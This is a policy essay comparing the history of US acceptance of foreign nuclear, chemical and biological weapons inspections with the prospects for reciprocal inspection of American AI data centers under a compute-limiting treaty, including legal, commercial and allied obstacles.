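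The first list had more than 200 facilities, far more than the IAEA could afford to inspect. The United States and Britain had as many eligible sites as all the non-nuclear states combined, so full coverage would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia suggested concentrating on plants with advanced designs and those that competed in international markets. In 1981 the IAEA picked two commercial reactors and a fuel factory, and it moved on to others about every two years. From 1983 to 1985 its inspectors could also make some unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of a uranium enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio.

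In *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, White-Horton and Lane count 209 inspections at 14 facilities between 1981 and 1990. Since 1994, the IAEA has made more than 600 inspections at five Energy Department sites at the United States' own request, mostly to check plutonium and enriched uranium that the military no longer needed. By December 2020, the list of facilities eligible for inspection had grown to nearly 300, but the IAEA was inspecting only one, a storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *IAEA Safeguards*. In 2022, the agency had one site under safeguards in the United States and two in China, Hiroshima for Peace reports.

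Hibbs attributes the low numbers mainly to cost and to how little the inspectors would learn. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that checking all the nuclear material at about 875 sites in eight nuclear-armed states would take 35,000 person-days a year, when the IAEA was using 8,200 for all its work. For years the agency added inspections in these states only if the inspections had a specific benefit or a member would pay for them.

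The United States opened sites that the IAEA had little reason to visit, so the lack of inspections is not evidence that the United States refused them. But opening them is weak evidence that it would accept inspections with more at stake. The NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so finding nothing wrong at a civilian reactor does not show that the country is complying with a limit.

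### The Additional Protocol and the national security exclusion

After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium near a building where inspectors were checking declared material. The agency's members then negotiated a Model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more and gives inspectors access to more places, sometimes at two hours' notice.

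Germany, Japan, Canada, Belgium and Spain led the opposition to strong provisions in the protocol, repeating the 1967 complaint that the United States had little credibility in asking for terms that would not apply to itself. President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to accept the whole protocol, except at locations of direct national security significance. Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation, told the Senate that there might have been no protocol without this promise (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2004). Wulf wanted the Senate to ratify the protocol, so he had reason to stress the promise's effect, but his account fits what happened in 1967.

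The American protocol contains the full text of the model protocol and adds two rights for the United States. Article 1.b, the national security exclusion, lets it deny inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance and to related locations and information. Article 1.c lets it admit inspectors under managed access instead, for example after staff have covered equipment and logged off computers.

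The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies. Ambassador Linton Brooks testified that it could apply it "unilaterally and without explanation", and that the IAEA had no right to question the decision. The exclusion can even cover some locations in the civilian nuclear program. In 2002 the American ambassador in Vienna told the agency to expect "full and repeated use" of both rights.

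The United States signed the protocol in June 1998 and the Senate consented in March 2004, but it did not take effect until January 2009. There was little open opposition. The committee had approved it 19 to 0, and the nuclear industry's trade association had said the reporting and inspections would not be a burden. Much of the delay seems to have come from preparation. Congress had to pass a law, agencies had to write regulations, and security officials had to work out what inspectors might learn at each sensitive site.

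BIS, which would run a chip mandate, already has some of the administrative structure for this. NRC licensees send their protocol reports to its Treaty Compliance Division, according to the NRC's *International Safeguards*.

Wulf also warned that American practice would set precedents. Because most clauses were the same in every country's protocol, he wanted officials to ask whether Iran, for example, should have each right the United States claimed. Americans negotiating an AI treaty could ask the same about China, since a symmetric exclusion would let Beijing close a data center to inspectors without explanation.

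### The 1987 missile treaty

The IAEA is an international agency, but in 1987 the United States had to decide whether to admit inspectors from its main rival, the Soviet Union. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. According to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), the United States was almost always the side demanding verification, and the Soviet Union often resisted.

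In March 1987 American negotiators asked for inspections and "a permanent presence" at key installations, NZPA-Reuter reported in *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*. They also wanted challenge inspections of factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice, according to Time. The Soviet position then changed, and declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that by the end of the year most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections were coming from Moscow.

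American officials now had to think about Soviet inspectors in American factories. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, said the prospect was dividing the intelligence community, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. One plan under discussion would have allowed challenge inspections at two hours' notice and stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country.

Washington dropped the demand for access to any site. An anonymous senior official explained in the Los Angeles Times article *Cheating on Arms Treaty Not Worth It, Experts Say* that "we don't want the Soviets to go anytime, anywhere, anyplace in the United States." Such access was also less necessary because the Soviet Union had agreed to give up these missiles everywhere, so any missile found after the elimination period would be a violation.

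The retreat made cheating easier to hide. Estimates of the number of missiles each side might have in undeclared warehouses ran as high as 300. Michael Krepon, a verification specialist, had high confidence that the United States would detect missile tests but low confidence in the declared inventory. In the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA's deputy director conceded that the treaty couldn't rule out hidden missiles. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and without refusal would have gone further. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, both governments accepted less transparency to protect their security.

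The remaining inspection rights were still intrusive. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The Americans needed this at Votkinsk, where the Soviets assembled the permitted SS-25 missile, because the SS-25's first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. Its second stage was longer, at 3.07 meters instead of 2.87. Inspectors could scan rail cars leaving the plant and look inside a missile canister eight times a year.

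No American plant posed a similar problem, but the United States accepted Soviet inspectors at a rocket motor factory in Magna, Utah, "for reasons of reciprocity", according to the official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The first 21 inspectors arrived on July 2, 1988. They could stop, measure and weigh any vehicle above a certain size but could not enter the plant. Magna is the best evidence that American officials will sometimes accept an inspection simply because the other side has accepted one.

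The INF Treaty gave both countries the same inspection rights, but the Soviet Union had more to inspect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites in the first 60 days. Soviet teams made 31 inspections at 21 American sites, some of them in Western Europe. The Soviet Union also destroyed 1,846 missiles, and the United States destroyed 846. Five NATO countries that hosted American missiles signed agreements to admit Soviet inspectors.

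### Chemical weapons and the president's power to refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and covers private industry. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague make routine visits to declared chemical plants, and any party can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The host may use managed access to protect secrets but has no right under the convention to refuse the inspection.

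In the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States proposed very intrusive challenge inspections in 1984, but by 1991 it was arguing for giving the inspected country more control over them.

Congress went further in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Section 307 lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The act also forbids sending samples that inspectors collect in the United States to a foreign laboratory, although the convention provides for analysis at approved laboratories in other countries. If a company refuses entry, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection.

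The IAEA agreed to the nuclear exclusion in the text of the protocol, but the other parties to the chemical convention never agreed to section 307. A president who used it to block a challenge inspection would comply with American law but break the treaty. Arms control specialists warned that other governments would copy the exemptions.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention spent a lot of time in the United States. They monitored the plants that destroyed American chemical weapons whenever the plants were operating, until the last one finished in July 2023. Routine inspections of private industry began in 2000, three years late, because Congress and the Commerce Department had been slow to write the rules. No government requested a challenge inspection anywhere during the convention's first 25 years, so the president's power to refuse one went untested in that period.

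Preparing for inspectors also had an unexpected benefit. Ronald Lehman, a former director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in 2004 that studies of managed access for the chemical treaty had exposed counterintelligence weaknesses that needed fixing whether or not inspectors came.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. Under the 2001 draft, members would have had to declare certain laboratories and production plants, accept some randomly chosen visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

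On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes, and the talks collapsed. He said the draft would do little to catch cheats, would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and might weaken export controls.

The draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have applied to Russia and China too, but equal treatment wasn't enough to win American support. Washington considered the draft's protections for secrets inadequate. Part of the American objection had technical merit, because vaccine makers and weapons makers can use the same equipment, and a laboratory can dispose of a small culture before inspectors arrive.

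The government was also protecting its own secret work. Less than two months after the rejection, The New York Times revealed classified American biodefense projects, including one to build a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Bush administration was also skeptical of several other treaties, so a different president might have tried to amend the draft.

### New START

The New START treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's declared bases for long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. The treaty didn't limit warheads in storage, and inspectors couldn't demand access to undeclared sites.

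The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States, and it suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The United States responded by withholding data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, an example of what Keohane calls contingency. The treaty expired in February 2026.

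For nine years, Russian officers regularly inspected American nuclear bases, so it would be hard to argue that the US military never admits a rival to its most sensitive sites. But the military knew in advance which bases the Russians could visit and what they could look at.

### What the cases have in common

| Agreement | What the United States opened | What it kept closed | Inspections in the United States | Same duties for rivals? |
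|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary offer, 1980 | Civilian nuclear sites on its own list | Anything of direct national security significance | 209 in the first decade, later mostly at its own request | No |
| Additional Protocol, 2009 | More civilian sites and information | The same, at its sole discretion | Officials expected very few | No |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Declared missile sites and the gates of one factory | Undeclared sites and the factory's interior | Some of the 31 made in the first 60 days (the others were at American bases in Europe), plus resident inspectors | Yes |
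| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Declared sites, and in principle any other | Any site the president withholds | Constant at working destruction plants | Yes |
| Biological protocol, rejected 2001 | Nothing | Everything | None | Yes, in the draft |
| New START, 2011 | Declared bases | Stored warheads and undeclared sites | Up to 18 a year | Yes |

Every inspection agreement the United States joined covered only a few declared sites and exempted secrets, apart from the chemical convention's provision for challenge inspections, which Congress undercut. Not all of these agreements placed the same duties on rivals.

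The third condition fits less well. When the American voluntary offer took effect, neither the Soviet Union nor China had made one. All five nuclear-weapon states now have voluntary-offer agreements, but Hibbs describes those of China, France and Russia as narrower than the American and British ones. In 2004 Brooks called the United States the only nuclear-weapon state to have accepted the model protocol in full. In both cases Washington took on more than its rivals because it wanted the cooperation of non-nuclear states and expected inspections to reveal little. Where inspectors would see weapons or military bases, it insisted that its rival accept inspection too.

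The United States has accepted foreign inspectors at home, but in these six cases it never gave them the right to visit any site they chose without keeping some way to refuse. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially since different presidents and Senates made the decisions. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would fit this record in one respect, because the United States could veto a challenge inspection. However, the treaty's continuous monitoring of almost every American AI cluster would have no precedent.

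### Baker's lessons for AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is an early and fairly optimistic account of what this history means for AI. It considers rules on training with thousands of specialized chips, with inspectors using mechanisms built into the chips to check compliance. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems would be no worse than ones nuclear negotiators overcame.

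The United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and nearly every country has declared its nuclear energy facilities. These are precedents for disclosing the locations of data centers, which a government might want to keep secret. Baker's rough calculations also suggest that inspecting large data centers would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards, or less.

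The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. Weaker earlier systems did have major failures, most seriously when IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed secret ones. Baker acknowledges that the strong systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. Any undiscovered violations would also be missing from the record.

Baker recommends developing ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' data, and starting with a limited system that governments can expand later. Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected whole national industries, and the superpowers tried on-site inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

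The Chip Security Act could make a partial start by funding better location checks and giving officials practice in using them. But it would not create the precedents that matter most for reciprocity, because it would not open any American data center to inspection.

Baker calls a problem manageable if at least one nuclear system overcame a problem as difficult. A weakness of this standard is that an AI treaty might face all of these problems together. The INF Treaty dealt with a hostile military, the IAEA with a large civilian industry and the chemical convention with private companies' secrets, but their separate successes don't show that one system could handle all three at once. Baker also thought states would be less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear verification, because they gave AI security a relatively low priority in 2023. They would be more willing if they came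 to see AI as a comparable danger.

### How chips differ from missiles and reactors

Inspectors at Votkinsk could tell a legal missile from a banned one by a difference of 20 centimeters. At a reactor, inspectors can measure the uranium and compare it with the operator's accounts. An AI chip has no outward sign of whether its use is permitted. Inspectors posted at the gates of a data center, as Soviet officers were at Magna, could count the chips going in and out but would learn little about what they compute. In this respect AI chips are more like the laboratories in the biological protocol, the one proposal that the United States rejected.

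The national security exclusion would also do more damage in an AI treaty than it does in the NPT. Under the NPT, the sites the United States keeps closed may legally contain nuclear weapons, so the exclusion hides activities that the treaty permits. A limit on AI training would apply to the United States too, and its military could break the limit using chips exempt from inspection. American negotiators therefore could not copy the clause and expect China to treat it as harmless.

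In the first weeks of the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union opened six times as many sites to inspection as the United States, which made equal inspection rights easy for Americans to support. An AI treaty would also shift the burden to the United States, which would host most of the inspections.

Inspecting privately owned sites has precedent. A private company ran the plant at Magna, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers thousands of commercial sites around the world. But cloud companies hold their customers' data as well as their own secrets, so many more businesses would have a reason to object.

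The United States also needed the cooperation of the countries that complained in 1967 and the 1990s. West Germany and Japan could refuse to join the NPT, and a weak protocol would have left inspectors less able to find secret weapons programs. Malaysia might make the same complaint about tracking AI chips, but the United States can attach conditions to its exports without Malaysia's signature, whereas a treaty would require China's.

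## Whether the United States and its allies would accept the same rules now

The current US government would almost certainly refuse a treaty that opened American data centers to foreign inspectors. It has repeatedly rejected international control of AI since September 2025, and even the Americans who want to slow AI down mostly propose domestic checks. Several allied governments are more willing to discuss common rules. A treaty would burden them differently depending on whether they host AI chips, help make them or already regulate AI under their own laws.

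### What the White House has rejected

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center, a think tank, noted a change of tone. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI.

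Kratsios also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", as the think tank CSIS reported in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept inspections meant to prevent it. The administration's alternative to global governance was to export American AI technology so that other countries could build their own AI industries on it.

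Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains, that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) described his alternative as "innovation sovereignty", which measures a country's independence by what it can contribute to future technology.

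On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). A day earlier, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for a global oversight body, but the United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the White House and its supporters as "lonely" in opposing ground rules set by governments.

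These statements are mostly about global institutions. A treaty under which the United States and China inspected each other would not need a central authority, and the administration has been more open to bilateral talks. During President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two countries agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so its use here doesn't imply that the talks are about the kind of system that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit.

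Neither measure limits training or lets anyone inspect a chip. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The dialogue was due to meet in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models, so each government would rely on the other to report its own accidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

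### Checks abroad and deregulation at home

The administration supports verification for chips overseas. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends exploring location verification on advanced AI chips to make sure they are not in "countries of concern". The plan also encourages innovation by removing regulations at home, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

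The two policies fit together if the aim is to keep the United States ahead. Location checks help deny chips to rivals, and deregulation lets American companies use theirs freely. The reciprocity gap would then serve that aim and not just be an accident of how Congress drafted the Chip Security Act. An administration with this aim would have no reason to close the gap unless it wanted something from China in return.

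The White House's 2026 proposal for a national AI framework would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. In August, the administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it still hadn't published the text a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

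### The cluster reports of 2023

The United States briefly required domestic owners to report their largest clusters of AI chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect the reports under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Developers also had to report on their most powerful models.

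The order set provisional thresholds. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had fast enough links and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Taking an H100 as capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 H100s

The order would have required the owner of the 100,000-chip data center in Virginia to report it, but a 90,000-chip data center would have fallen below the threshold. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would apply from 16 chips, a threshold 6,250 times lower. The order's reporting threshold for models was generally 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the level at which the treaty would ban training.

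In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists the order as defunct. No general federal duty to register AI chips in the United States appears to have replaced it.

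As a precedent for a treaty, the order shows that a president can demand a basic inventory from American owners without a new law from Congress, and that the next president can easily cancel the demand. The reports went only to the US government, and they covered sites so large that a foreign satellite could probably have found them anyway.

### Who would do the checking

Support for slowing AI grew quickly inside American companies in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

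The employees said that each company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Some experts suggested an agreement like those for nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. But the statement doesn't specify who would inspect whom, so an employee could sign it without agreeing that a Chinese official should inspect the company's data center.

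Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific, three-step proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei named METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example, and committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate with each other. Third, there would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking account of how hard it is to verify compliance.

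In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The principles include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause and wants to keep chip export controls on China.

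Embedded evaluators could find out what chips are computing, which location checks can't show. Someone with an employee's access to a training team would probably know about a large run before it started. But evaluators at a lab would see only that lab's work, not what its cloud provider's other customers were doing.

Whether this could develop into foreign inspection depends on the third step. An embedded evaluator need not be American, and a treaty could add evaluators whom China trusts, but Amodei's first two steps don't provide for that. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticizes an earlier plan of Amodei's for being built around a closed group of states, with universal participation only as a long-term aspiration.

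The companies have gone somewhat further than their government. Hallas noted that the twenty countries' call resembled Anthropic's proposal for a global AI body. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight just as Trump rejected it.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "police yourselves". On December 3 the companies agreed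 to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors would answer to the companies that hire them, and none of the reported terms gives a foreign government any access.

Congress has stricter proposals. One bill, GAAIA, would have a federal agency license independent auditors and would require frontier developers to use one. The auditors would judge whether a company followed its own rules and whether its precautions were adequate. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praises the auditing requirement but notes that the bill doesn't force a company to follow the auditor's advice.

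The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. This would bring American law closer to the draft treaty than any other current proposal would. But China would still have to rely on American officials for evidence of compliance, because an American department would enforce the ban.

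| Proposal | Restraint on American companies | Who would check | Foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee statement | None yet, only tools for a later slowdown | Unspecified | Possible, but unspecified |
| Amodei's plan | Testing, audits and limits on pace | Evaluators inside the labs | Perhaps in the third step |
| White House accord | Internal controls | Auditors the companies hire | None in the reported terms |
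| GAAIA | Regular safety audits | Federally licensed auditors | Not the bill's purpose |
| Sanders-Casar bill | A ban and a pause | Presumably a new US department | A treaty would have to add them |

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that leading companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. That is a reasonable worry about any rule that only large companies can afford to follow, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that verification is impossible. His reaction suggests that the White House would also resist a treaty, since he was objecting to rules that Americans would write and enforce.

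### Senate consent

A more sympathetic president would still need the Senate, because the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48.

The president can also make an international agreement that Congress approves by simple majorities in both houses, although opponents would probably argue that a limit on a whole industry and its military uses should be made by treaty. A president acting alone can set up a dialogue or an incident channel, as Trump has done, but could hardly make private companies accept cameras and inspectors that way. Requiring them to would take legislation, whatever form the agreement took.

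Opinion polls suggest that voters might support the domestic part of such a law. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. This is decent evidence of support for regulation in general, but it offers little evidence about support for a treaty, because respondents were not choosing whether to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

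### Searches of private data centers

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government can't use a treaty to escape constitutional limits. A treaty that simply ordered American companies to admit inspectors would therefore face a challenge in court.

The companies might lose. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required safety inspectors to get a warrant if a business refused to let them in, but they could get one by showing that the workplace was chosen under a neutral plan, without evidence that the business had broken the law. Congress could use the same approach for data centers, with a court approving routine visits under a published schedule.

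An exception lets officials inspect "closely regulated" industries without a warrant if the law limits when and how they do it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. It refused to add hotels. A court might find that frontier AI is more like firearms than hotels, but data centers currently lack the long history of close regulation that would make this an easy argument.

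Continuous monitoring is harder to justify constitutionally than an occasional visit. Scher and colleagues want cameras and sensors running all the time at sites that might belong to a small company with a few dozen chips. A judge who approved a two-day inspection might well reject that. Lowering the treaty's threshold also makes the constitutional problem worse, because a low threshold covers universities and ordinary businesses as well as companies that train frontier models.

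Consent would remove much of the constitutional obstacle to inspections. A company that agrees to an inspection can't complain that it was an unlawful search, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. If those five consented, perhaps in return for federal contracts or protection from lawsuits, inspectors could begin with most of the relevant chips. The government also needs no warrant to let inspectors into its own data centers, so the constitutional obstacle is smallest at military sites, although security objections are strongest there.

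A Malaysian company has less constitutional protection against the United States than an American one. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't cover a search of a foreigner's property in Mexico. Malaysian law still applies to a chip in Malaysia, but its owner probably couldn't use the US Constitution to resist an export check. The owner of an identical chip in Virginia could use it to resist a treaty inspection, even if Congress imposed the same duties on both owners.

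### Trade secrets

American labs and cloud companies would have their own information to protect, including model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training methods and data center layouts. They would also have customers' information to protect, and contracts may forbid cloud companies to show it to anyone.

US law treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing secrets it had promised to keep confidential. Monsanto lost part of its case because it had submitted some data knowing the government might disclose it. Congress might therefore lower the cost of a treaty by telling companies in advance what inspectors would see, though a frontier model's weights would be hard to price if they leaked.

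Counting chips would expose much less than rerunning part of a training job, because only the rerun requires access to code. Companies already let some outsiders see sensitive work, and Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators. But a company can choose its evaluators and sue them if they break a confidentiality agreement. It would have little chance of enforcing such an agreement against an inspector who reported to Beijing.

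### "No backdoors"

Chipmakers have a separate objection to tracking. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that building hidden controls into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and buyers didn't want it.

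The argument is strongest against kill switches, because a hacker who gained control of one could disable many data centers at once. It is weaker against a ping, although badly written software can introduce a flaw even if its purpose is harmless. It hardly applies to an auditor who reads serial numbers.

The security argument also applies to chips in the United States. Nvidia sells the same chips in Virginia and Malaysia, and a flaw in their security functions would be just as exploitable in either place. If anything, Americans have more to lose, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A company that considers tracking too dangerous for chips in the United States should worry about it abroad as well. A supporter of the export mandate who considers the software safe enough for Malaysia can't consistently reject it in Virginia as insecure.

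Foreign buyers may suspect that the US government will use the mechanism to spy or to cut off their chips in a dispute. American buyers have less reason to fear this from their own government, and they have few foreign chips to turn to, so Nvidia might lose few sales under a purely domestic mandate. But under a treaty, China would receive some of the evidence, and American owners might then distrust the mechanism about as much as Malaysian owners do now.

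Nvidia's own conduct has weakened its position. Reber distinguished hidden controls from open, optional software that the customer runs. Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which is still open but no longer optional for them. The company seems to have decided that tracking is acceptable if Nvidia writes the software and applies it abroad, so its security argument looks much narrower than it did in 2025.

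### Countries that host exported chips

Chip owners in countries such as Malaysia, Britain and Brazil would fall under the Chip Security Act whether or not their governments approved. A symmetric treaty would add few location checks for them, but it would also check how they use their chips, which might be much more intrusive. Their governments would, however, have a say in the rules and some access to the results.

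Some of these governments want international oversight. Besides the twenty that called for a new body in September, Brazil's President Lula called in his General Assembly speech for regulation of AI and large technology companies. France's President Macron wants each region to develop its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

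Governments can more easily support oversight that mainly restrains others. Countries outside the United States and China host relatively little AI compute, and few of them have a company near the frontier. A government with no plans for large training runs would give up little under a training limit. France might give up more, because Macron also wants it to develop its own frontier models. His proposal for audits is compatible with a treaty, but a limit of 10²⁴ operations would keep those models far from the frontier.

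Other hosts have stayed closer to Washington. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration in February 2025, partly because it thought the declaration didn't adequately address national security. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Members of such groups have an interest in keeping access to American chips, so they may be slow to demand inspections in Virginia, even if they would welcome them.

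### Countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would matter far more to a treaty than their stocks of chips suggest. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the processors.

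Japan and the Netherlands already restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. In 2023 Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment, with easier terms for 42 friendly destinations, and the Netherlands introduced its own licenses for advanced chip-printing machines. Both governments acted after pressure from the United States. These controls are evidence that both countries would accept a similar treaty rule on transfers. But export controls show little about whether either country would accept inspectors at home.

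The United States has mostly dealt with suppliers by pressing them to match its controls. The AI Action Plan recommends using secondary tariffs and the foreign direct product rule against allies that replace the American goods Washington has withheld, and the MATCH Act would add a deadline. This pressure can work for export rules because the United States controls parts and technology that the suppliers need. But a treaty would require inspectors to watch production lines where companies guard their methods closely, and a cap on output like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft would directly reduce the suppliers' sales.

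A supplier might still prefer a treaty to the present arrangement. American policy already prevents it from making some sales in China, and under a symmetric treaty it would at least know that American data centers faced limits too. South Korea has particular reasons to want stable rules, because Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China and depend on the United States for technology and customers. Its government has also shown some interest in discussing AI internationally, having convened the 2025 Security Council debate, as the United Nations transcript records. Opening its memory factories to inspectors would be a much larger commitment.

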